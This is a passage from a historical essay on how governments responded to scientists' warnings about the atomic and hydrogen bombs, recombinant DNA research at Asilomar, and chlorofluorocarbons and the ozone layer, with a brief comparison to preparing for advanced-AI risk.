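In the same memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that radioactive fallout would kill civilians and that this might rule out using the bomb on moral grounds. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that they proposed the bomb as "a counter-threat" to a German one and wanted production to start even if Britain never meant to attack with it. The two governments acted on the calculation, but there is little sign that the moral reservation influenced them.

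### The scientists who opposed a surprise attack

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten and plainly had no bomb, which removed the original reason for building one. Bohr had already urged Roosevelt and Churchill to discuss international control with the Soviet Union, and they had refused. Szilard tried to see Roosevelt about the long-term consequences of using the bomb. CERN Courier recounts that he got Einstein to write another letter of introduction. Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him.

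On 11 June a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the Nobel laureate James Franck, completed what became known as the Franck Report. Szilard was one of the committee's seven members. They expected other countries to overcome the American head start in three or four years, whatever Washington kept secret. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an international agreement needed. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from many countries.

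Officials put the question of a demonstration to a panel of four physicists: Fermi, Arthur Compton, Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the cyclotron, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb. On 16 June the panel replied that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The physicists fairly acknowledged that they had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised, though they had just given military advice.

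Szilard then organised a petition, and 70 scientists at Chicago signed the final version, dated 17 July. They asked President Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. The army handled the delivery, and Truman almost certainly did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The panel's advice may not have mattered much either, because the government had largely decided before it heard from founders on either side. On 1 June, two weeks before the panel replied, a committee under the Secretary of War had recommended using the bomb without warning.

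### The committee report of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse. Its designers can make the explosion larger, almost without limit, by adding fuel. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build one since the war, and he began pressing for an all-out programme after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Yet they thought a concerted attempt had a better than even chance of producing one within five years, and they still recommended making more nuclear material and developing atomic weapons for the battlefield.

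Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that its power had no natural limit, so it could become "a weapon of genocide". They thought an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from developing one. If the Soviets attacked with theirs, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb. By choosing not to build one, the country could show that total war might have limits.

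Fermi and Rabi wrote separately. They used harsher moral language than the majority, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but they linked American restraint to a proposal that the president invite other countries to pledge not to develop the bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test and atomic bombs would still be available for retaliation. Their position left the United States more room than the majority's did to go ahead if the Soviet Union refused.

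Teller's allies thought it reckless to let the Soviets build the hydrogen bomb first. Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez lobbied in Washington, where Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, strongly supported them. Lewis Strauss, a financier on the Atomic Energy Commission, was outvoted three to two and wrote directly to Truman. The military chiefs told Truman that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Even the advisory committee was less united than its report suggested. The chemist Glenn Seaborg missed the meeting but had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to oppose the programme.

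On 31 January 1950 Truman met for about seven minutes with his three senior advisers on the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could build one, the advisers said yes, and he decided to go ahead.

Teller's existing design did not work. Early in 1951, he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did. Oppenheimer later described it as "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue against it, and Hinton used to paraphrase this remark when people asked about his own research. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

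### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Strauss became chairman of the commission in 1953, and that December it suspended Oppenheimer's access to secret work. Most of the charges concerned left-wing friends and relatives whom security officers had known about for years. The one new charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and discouraged others from working on it. At the hearing in the spring of 1954, Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more".

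The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing, and voted two to one against restoring his clearance. In June the commission agreed by four to one. The majority cited his associations and character, and denied holding his opinions against him. They had some basis for this, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviets. But his clearance was due to expire the next day, which suggests that the commissioners wanted to make an example of him. In 2022 the US energy secretary cancelled the decision because the process had been unfair.

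### Offering a weapon and asking for restraint

The main requests from this period only partly support the idea that governments listen to founders who offer them a new capability and overrule those who ask for restraint.

| Request | Kind | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard's patent, 1934 | Capability | Britain funded nothing |
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | Capability | A committee and $6,000 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum and MAUD report, 1940–41 | Capability | Led to a full programme |
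| Secrecy about fission, 1940 | Restraint | The government left it to physicists, who succeeded |
| Franck Report and petition, 1945 | Restraint | Rejected or undelivered |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | Restraint on the army | Became law |
| Advisory committee's report, 1949 | Restraint | Truman overruled it |

The founders of nuclear physics who proposed a weapon got very little government support until they could estimate how much uranium it needed and how long it would take to build. Even then they depended on Vannevar Bush, who was not one of the field's founders but had access to the president. The historian Alex Wellerstein considers Bush probably the most important person in getting the Manhattan Project started.

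Civilian control is the best evidence against the hypothesis. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey, who had discovered heavy hydrogen, campaigned against it along with hundreds of younger scientists from the wartime laboratories. Truman withdrew his support for the bill, and in August 1946 he signed McMahon's alternative, which created a civilian-run Atomic Energy Commission.

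But the founders were divided here too, since Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence had at first endorsed the army's bill. Much of the pressure came from insiders who were not founders of the field, and officials in Truman's own budget office opposed military control for their own reasons. The new law settled who would hold the bomb, which was much easier for a government to concede than giving up the bomb itself. It kept strict secrecy and did not reduce the number of bombs.

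The requests that failed in 1945 and 1949 would have required the United States to hold back during a war or while a rival was catching up. Both times, other founders of equal standing gave the government the advice it preferred. These cases don't show what Truman would have done if Teller and Lawrence had agreed with Oppenheimer, though his question about the Russians suggests that he would have built the bomb anyway. Ord (2022) cautions that the bomb's development might not have gone the same way twice, and the same few physicists appear in several rows of the table, so the table is closer to one case than to seven.

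### Who was heard, and who was right

Nearly all of these founders' views reached officials, and the clearest exception was Szilard's petition. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power reached the public, but there is no evidence that it changed any policy. The British physicists clearly influenced the decision of 1941, and Einstein's letter had a small effect. The campaign for civilian control contributed to a law. The Franck Report and the 1949 report did not change the decisions they addressed.

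Rutherford's claim was correct about the methods of 1933. The unqualified version that most people read was proved wrong within ten years, when Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. Szilard was right that a chain reaction could produce a bomb, and he, Bohr and Bush foresaw the nuclear arms race with what Wellerstein calls truly visionary clarity. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable but mistaken. Gosling writes that the Germans were little nearer to a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning.

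The Franck committee's estimate of three or four years was about right, as the first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years. The committee's claim that a surprise attack would cause an arms race is harder to assess, since Stalin had started a bomb programme during the war and had spies at Los Alamos. The 1949 advisers were right that a hydrogen bomb was likely within five years.

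Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have persuaded Japan to surrender, or whether a pledge would have stopped the hydrogen bomb, because no government tried either. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision, and Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. This evidence counts against the majority's hope of leading by example, but less against Fermi and Rabi's proposal to ask the Soviets first.

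## Recombinant DNA: the biologists who stopped their own experiments, 1973–1983

After the war Leo Szilard moved from physics to molecular biology, where he studied the viruses that infect bacteria. In the 1970s that young field had its own dispute about dangerous research. Time's *Doomsday* compared the biologists' appeal for restraint with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to keep fission secret. The biologists had the easier task, because no enemy was racing them and only a handful of laboratories could do the work. They also asked for much less, a pause of some months in a few kinds of experiment.

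### Joining DNA from different species

DNA carries an organism's instructions for making proteins. Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined together from different sources, often from species that could never breed. By 1973 the usual method had four steps:

1. An enzyme cuts the DNA of interest wherever a certain short sequence occurs.
2. The same enzyme cuts open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome.
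3. The cut ends match, so they stick together, and a second enzyme seals the joins.
4. A bacterium takes up the enlarged ring and copies it whenever it divides.

Within a day, one bacterium can become 100 billion, all carrying the foreign gene. Biologists mostly used *Escherichia coli* because they knew it better than any other organism, but it also lives in the human gut. The laboratory strain, K-12, came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s.

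Before this method existed, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry bacterial genes into animal cells. Janet Mertz, his graduate student, planned to do the reverse and put SV40's genes into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, the virologist Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg in alarm. Pollack feared that the bacteria would settle in people's guts and that cancer would spread like an infection.

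Berg thought the call outrageous, but after consulting colleagues he couldn't convince himself that the risk was zero. In archive recordings used in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he explains that he would have taken the risk alone but doubted he had the right to impose it on the people around him. By early 1972 he had put off the experiment. Berg was clearly a founder of the field, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980 for his work on recombinant DNA, but a much less eminent scientist had to raise the alarm with him.

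### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, discovered that an enzyme from Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco left the matching "sticky" ends described above. Mertz recalls that a procedure only Stanford had been able to manage became one a bright high school student might attempt. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to antibiotics and grew the hybrid in *E. coli*.

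Boyer described this in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal scientific meetings. Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards, and they set aside half an hour on the last morning. A majority of those present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, and a smaller majority voted to make the letter public. In the letter, Singer and Söll warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

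The Academy asked Berg to lead a study group, which met for a day in April 1974. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975, later reconstructed these events from archives and interviews. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, the geneticist Norton Zinder remarked that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so in July. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

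- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have
- linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA that copies itself

The Berg letter asked only for careful thought before anyone put other animal DNA into bacteria. It also asked the NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting. Its eleven signatories included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. The letter acknowledged that the concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

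Many scientists protested the moratorium, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed it. One company that sold cutting enzymes enclosed a notice that customers must not use them for the deferred experiments. In Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people, the Medical Research Council imposed what was in effect a ban.

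### Matching the barrier to the hazard

About 150 people met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had chosen the scientists. Four lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, and the journalists promised not to file stories until the meeting ended.

A group of plasmid specialists made the first proposals, which divided experiments into six classes of hazard. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked those who had handled organisms capable of causing an epidemic to raise their hands. The specialists sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. The founders of gene splicing were making judgments about infectious disease, though most of them had trained in biochemistry.

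Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes Berg's recollection that the debate turned when someone suggested giving each type of experiment its own risk estimate and a matching set of precautions. Participants no longer had to choose between a ban and a free-for-all. Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, England, supplied the other important idea, which was to breed bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. This became known as biological containment, as opposed to physical containment such as filters and airlocks. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the combined scheme:

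| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Physical barrier | Biological barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA of bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | Joining DNA of bacteria that don't normally swap genes | No pipetting by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray | Safer strains as they become available |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, filters, air pressure that keeps air flowing inward | Strains that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
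| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains confined to the laboratory |

Researchers were to postpone any experiment that copied DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copied genes for toxins, or grew more than ten litres of bacteria whose products might be harmful.

The two kinds of barrier multiply each other's effect. The NIH later required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million of its standard weakened strains be able to keep the inserted DNA going outside the laboratory. If someone poured a flask of 100 billion bacteria down a sink, about 1,000 could still keep it going. If a filter or a trap caught 99% of the spill first, the number would fall to about ten. This arithmetic also explains the limit on volume.

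The scientists still had no agreement by the third evening, when the lawyers spoke. Roger Dworkin said that an injured technician or neighbour could sue both a scientist and a university, and that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. The organisers sat up that night writing a statement. On the last morning Brenner forced a vote on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed that it should. Only four or five people opposed the final statement, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Cohen later said that people with contrary views had been afraid to voice them, so the consensus may have been weaker than it appeared.

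### What the organisers left out, and whom

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, announced at the start that the meeting would not discuss genetic change in humans or military uses. Berg later said that the participants had no control over germ warfare and that it seemed better to deal with the immediate problem. Limiting the agenda was probably necessary to reach any agreement in three and a half days. But it excluded the worst known use of the technique, as the Soviet Union was then secretly starting a large programme to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

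The guest list was narrow too. Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, an organisation of left-wing scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation and comparing the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. The group's best-known geneticist, Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, did not attend. Peterson writes that the organisers invited him but refused the younger member he suggested in his place. According to the Science History Institute, Beckwith was invited only after Pollack gave up his own invitation, and he declined because he did not want to be the only person arguing for a complete halt.

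Alexander Capron, another of the lawyers, told the scientists that defining an acceptable level of risk was an ethical judgment, and that their group was "not competent" to weigh risk against benefit for society. He was right, and nobody in the chapel had a good answer. Most of the scientists also didn't know that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg had found out a few weeks earlier and was furious, because it would make the exercise look self-serving.

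### From a conference statement to federal guidelines

The NIH committee that Berg's group had requested first met the day after the Asilomar conference and adopted the scientists' statement from the conference as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

Writing permanent guidelines took another 16 months. In the summer of 1975 the committee produced a draft that many biologists considered weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg criticised it, 48 biologists signed a protest, and in December the committee tightened the draft. In February 1976 Fredrickson held a public hearing before a panel that included ethicists, students and a judge, and he issued the guidelines in June. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3.

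The NIH had no legal power to regulate anyone. Its guidelines bound researchers through their grants, so companies could ignore them, though in practice they seem to have complied. Many scientists liked this arrangement because the NIH understood the research and could revise guidelines faster than a regulator could revise regulations. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the agency that wrote the rules also paid for the experiments.

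### The argument escapes the scientists

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work, and some of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held televised hearings in June and July 1976, where eminent scientists contradicted one another before a packed chamber. The city council asked for a halt to the riskier experiments, and the city set up a review board made up mostly of residents with no scientific training. In 1977 the council passed the resulting ordinance, which allowed the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra containment and health monitoring. Peterson dates the hearings to that year.

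Scientists had dreaded this kind of public involvement, but the board's members studied the evidence for months and reached conclusions close to the experts'. Other cities passed ordinances that, like Cambridge's, mostly added to the NIH guidelines instead of replacing them. The Cambridge episode is good evidence against the assumption that frightened lay people will simply prohibit things.

Congress was a more serious threat to the scientists' control. Senator Edward Kennedy had praised their caution in 1975 but complained that they were making public policy "in private". In 1977 he proposed an independent national commission to regulate the research, including research by companies, and the House considered a bill of its own. Many biologists lobbied hard against the bills, although the field's founders had asked government to act on their warning only a few years earlier. All the bills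 failed, which Peterson attributes partly to this lobbying and partly to disagreements within Congress.

Two senior biologists thought the guidelines far too weak. Erwin Chargaff, whose measurements of DNA had given Watson and Crick a vital clue to its structure, wrote a letter to *Science* in 1976. He asked why anyone would choose a host that lives inside people, and whether a few scientists had the right to counteract "the evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology and had attended Asilomar, suspected that evolution had kept the genes of bacteria and of higher organisms apart for a reason. He wanted the work confined to a few highly secure sites.

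Chargaff's question about the host was fair, and Brenner partly answered it with his weakened strains. Sinsheimer's argument depended on a natural barrier that turned out to be incomplete. Berg has since pointed out that cells and microbes take up foreign DNA all the time.

Watson moved in the opposite direction, from urging caution to opposing restrictions. At a meeting on tumour viruses in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer, and Watson objected that the dead could be people with no part in the research. He signed the Berg letter the next year. At Asilomar he called for an end to the moratorium without the proposed restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed since he signed. The tapes don't record an answer. Victor McElheny, who covered the meeting for the *New York Times*, described Watson as unwilling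 to let rules stop his work over risks that nobody could quantify. Watson later said he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter.

Hardy reports in *Decoding the Great Recombinant DNA Debate* that many participants remember the dispute as one of the most anguished in modern science. Berg still viewed it more favorably than Watson did. He thought scientists had gained public trust by raising the problem themselves, and would have lost that trust if someone else had raised the problem against them.

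### How biologists tested the fear

In an October 1976 debate, printed in The Harvard Crimson as *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), one speaker quoted the NIH's admission that the hazards could at present only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on". This uncertainty was hard to resolve because the guidelines often restricted the experiments that could settle the matter.

As early as 1975, Anderson and a colleague showed at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, and the plasmid specialists' report included calculations of how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb this evidence.

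In June 1977 about 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether an inserted gene could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to survive the stomach, attach to the intestinal wall, outcompete the bacteria already there, do damage, and pass to another person. K-12 had lost much of its ability to do these things during fifty years in the laboratory, and adding one gene or even a few wouldn't restore it. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, reported to Fredrickson that the participants agreed K-12 could not become an epidemic pathogen in this way.

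Pollack's original worry, a tumour virus inside a gut bacterium, remained. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a direct test with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents. They chose it because a minute dose infects a mouse, and infected mice make antibodies that a blood test can detect. The test was therefore likely to detect any working virus the bacteria delivered.

The team inserted the complete polyoma genome into plasmids, grew them in a weakened strain of *E. coli* under maximum containment, and fed or injected the living bacteria into mice. In 1979 they reported that none of these mice became infected. As a check, they cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmids and injected it alone. This did infect mice, so the plasmids had carried working viral genes.

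A second set of experiments used bacterial viruses instead of plasmids to carry the polyoma DNA. Injecting mice with viruses that carried two copies of the DNA end to end infected some of them, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. The biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that the team had found a new route of infection and that press reports had made the results sound too reassuring. They were right about the route, but researchers who worked with the natural virus faced a much greater danger, and nobody had proposed a moratorium on that work. The tests covered only one virus in one animal, so they could not rule out every hazard on Berg's list.

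A discovery in basic biology also suggested that the risk was lower than biologists had feared. In 1977 Richard Roberts and Phillip Sharp, who had both been at Asilomar, found that animal genes often contain stretches that a cell must cut out before it can make the protein. Bacteria can't cut them out, so an animal gene copied at random into *E. coli* will usually fail to produce anything useful or harmful.

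The NIH first substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978, and did so again several times over the next few years. By 1983 most routine experiments with K-12 were exempt. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin from recombinant *E. coli*, which the manufacturer grew in vats far larger than ten litres.

Relaxing the rules tested whether they had been preventing harm. If they had, accidents should have become more common as laboratories multiplied and dropped precautions, but they did not. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than their designers believed, so one of the main barriers had been less effective than planned, and still no harm resulted.

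### Caution or a bargain?

Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told attendees that people remember the original conference in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, or an elitist attempt to escape regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, leaned towards the third. He complained that the organisers considered only the hazards of experiments that the participants wanted to do, and ignored commercial and other uses. The historian Susan Wright went further in *Molecular Politics*, which treats Falmouth and two similar meetings as exercises in the "politics of risk assessment". In her account, specialists agreed on a narrow question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and advocates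 of the research then presented their answer as if it covered all the hazards. The concern that K-12 might pass its new genes to tougher strains received less attention.

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study how science and democracy relate, are more concerned with how later scientists use the memory of Asilomar. They object to the lesson that researchers should first identify the risks of a new technology and the public and the law should then respond. They argue that this lets scientists decide which questions count before anyone else joins in.

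Plenty of evidence supports the charge of self-interest. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's dangerous. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his own work. Many participants openly wanted to forestall outside regulation, and they succeeded.

But the critics' reading doesn't easily explain why Berg and dozens of other biologists complained in 1975 that the NIH's draft was too lax. People who only wanted to be left alone would have welcomed it. Self-interest also doesn't explain why the Cambridge review board accepted research in which it had no stake. The scientists' interests do help to explain who wrote the rules and what those rules left out. Good evidence supported the relaxation of the rules after 1978, regardless of who stood to gain.

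The organisers of the 2025 meeting tried to correct the earlier omissions by inviting about 300 people, including social scientists, artists and 60 younger "next-generation leaders", and by putting biological weapons on the agenda. Capron had told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that in 1975 scientists queued at the only payphone to tell their laboratories about exciting new experiments, although the meeting was meant to address the dangers. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan defended the original choice of experts because so few people could do the work then. He doubts that a similar meeting could control a technology that is now cheap and widespread, and thinks researchers should no longer decide such matters alone.

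### A precedent for acting early?

Katja Grace studied the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute two years before AI researchers met at Asilomar to agree on a set of principles. She wanted to know whether people had ever successfully prepared for risks like those of advanced AI, which sceptics considered unusually hard to prepare for. She compared the conference with preparation for AI risks on six features: whether the risk was new, eminent scientists were unconcerned, the prediction was complicated, the remedy was useful only against that risk, people could learn little from mistakes, and they acted at least 15 years ahead.

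Asilomar roughly resembled the AI case on four of the six. It differed on scientific support and timing. Leading biologists ran the whole effort, whereas AI researchers seldom led work on AI risk in 2015, though Hinton and Bengio have since changed that. The biologists were worried about experiments they could do the following week, and Baltimore told Grace that they had spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for taking an unproven risk seriously, but not much of one for preparing decades in advance.

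Grace also asked whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose a laboratory strain escaped once a month and better procedures halved the rate. If the strain caused stomach aches, there would be half as many. If it could destroy civilisation, the procedures would delay the disaster by about a month. Grace doubts that the scientists would have shut down a large part of their field on suspicion alone, given how much they wanted to continue. The moratorium doesn't show whether they would have, because it covered few experiments and the scientists who proposed it had kept it narrow partly so that others would accept it.

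### Heard, obeyed and mostly mistaken

Other biologists heeded the founders' warning within weeks, and by 1976 newspapers, city councils and Congress were debating it, often in ways the founders disliked.

The evidence that governments acted on researchers' warnings is stronger here than in the cases of lead or the bomb. The Berg letter asked for an NIH committee, guidelines and an international conference, and all three followed within two years. The guidelines included a distinctive idea from Asilomar, the use of weakened bacteria. No accident with recombinant DNA had occurred to force the government to act. Without Berg, someone else would probably have raised the issue, since Pollack and the younger scientists at the Gordon Conference already had, but a less prominent group probably couldn't have stopped the experiments worldwide.

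Later evidence did not support the specific fears that *E. coli* might spread cancer or cause epidemics. Berg and his colleagues had claimed only that such dangers were possible, and said at Asilomar that many might prove "less serious and/or less probable" than they suspected. They deserve credit for writing that possibility into the plan, though not for foreseeing a danger. Watson was closer to the truth about the size of the risk, but his stated reason, that nobody could measure it, would have applied equally to a technique that turned out to be deadly.

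## The ozone layer: two chemists' warning and its opponents, 1974–1990

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Unlike Paul Berg and his colleagues, who could stop the experiments that worried them, they had no power to stop the use of these gases. Companies were putting CFCs into refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, and American production had grown by nearly 9% a year through the 1960s.

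Thomas Midgley, who had washed his hands in tetraethyl lead for reporters, also led the team that developed CFCs as refrigerants in the late 1920s. Older refrigerants could burn, corrode pipes or kill people. In 1930 Midgley inhaled the new gas and blew out a candle with it. This demonstration was more accurate than the one with lead, since CFCs don't burn and aren't poisonous in small amounts. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, annual sales of CFC-powered aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion.

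### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

Ozone is oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. A layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs attack this layer in four steps:

1. CFCs leak into the air and stay there. They don't dissolve in rain or react with other gases, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes straight through them.
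2. Over decades, air currents carry them into the stratosphere, where harsher ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out of the fourth step unchanged and can start again at the third. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound and drifts back down.

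Two American researchers, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had worked out the chlorine cycle before Molina and Rowland published, but Molina and Rowland identified a far larger source of chlorine. Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) describes an earlier fight over whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, and how tests of the space shuttle's engines then drew attention to chlorine.

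Molina and Rowland also calculated that the amount of CFCs in the air would increase to roughly 10 to 30 times its 1974 level even if production did not grow. When factories release a long-lived gas at a steady rate, it builds up until the air holds about as many years' worth of emissions as the gas lasts. In 1974 the air held about five years' worth of CFCs, and they estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years. Because the gases take so long to rise to the stratosphere, any damage would keep growing for years after factories stopped releasing them.

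### "No conceivable hazard"

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, discovered that CFCs were in the air. He had invented a detector that could find them at a few parts in 100 billion, which makes him a founder of the study of trace gases in the atmosphere. He wanted to know whether the summer haze over rural England came from industry, and CFCs were a good marker of industrial air because they had no significant natural source. The government refused to fund him, but he got a semi-official place on a research ship and found the gases far out at sea.

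In 1973 James Lovelock wrote that the presence of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the atmosphere "constitutes no conceivable hazard". The amounts were minute, and he had chosen these gases as a marker because they didn't react with anything. *The Discovery of Global Warming* says he also didn't want to stir up environmentalists. He later said he had meant that the gases posed no toxic hazard. That was correct, but his original claim was broader, and by the end of that year Molina and Rowland had thought of a different hazard.

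Lovelock and Rowland both started from Lovelock's measurements, which implied that nearly all the CFCs ever made were still in the air. Lovelock found this stability reassuring, while Rowland wanted to know where the gases would eventually go. Neither man was a specialist in the stratosphere. Rowland had made his name studying radioactive atoms, so a critic could have accused him too of working outside his field, but he and Molina took their calculation to Harold Johnston of Berkeley, who knew the chemistry of ozone from the dispute over aircraft.

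Lovelock at first thought Rowland was going too far in campaigning against CFCs and called for a "bit of British caution" (New Statesman, 2012). He eventually concluded that his 1973 statement was completely wrong, according to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ5. A Mystery Solved*.

### The manufacturers' case

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs and once GM's partner in making tetraethyl lead, replied that the theory was a calculation and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. In 1975 newspaper advertisements, it promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone. Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier. The industry also warned of lost jobs and sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British meteorologist who rejected the theory.

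DuPont was right about the measurements. Ozone varies naturally by several per cent from season to season and year to year, enough to hide any loss CFCs had caused by then. But waiting for a measurable loss meant accepting a larger one later, because most of the CFCs already released had not yet reached the stratosphere. Regulators could avoid that delay only by deciding from the chemistry.

Rowland said publicly, including to Congress, that companies should stop using CFCs as propellants. Because of this, hardly any university chemistry department invited him to speak for nearly a decade, and industry groups avoided him for twelve years, according to New Statesman. In 1974 he was a respected chemist but not yet recognised as a founder of any field of atmospheric science. He shared the Nobel Prize with Molina and the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen in 1995.

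### The American ban on spray cans

In 1976 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs as propellants in most aerosols. *The Hole Story* (1992), a sceptical account in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, attributes the ban to an environmentalist campaign. The campaigners mattered, but their whole case came from Molina and Rowland. There had been no accident and no measured loss of ozone, so it is hard to find another explanation for why the government singled out CFCs.

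The ban also cost little. Spray cans worked well with other propellants, such as butane, or with a hand pump, and many shoppers had given up CFC sprays before it took effect. The ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam or the cleaning of electronics, where CFCs had no such easy replacement. Most other countries did much less.

### The estimates rise, then fall

The Academy's panels tried to predict how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions continued at about the current rate:

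| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% |
| 1979 | 16.5% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

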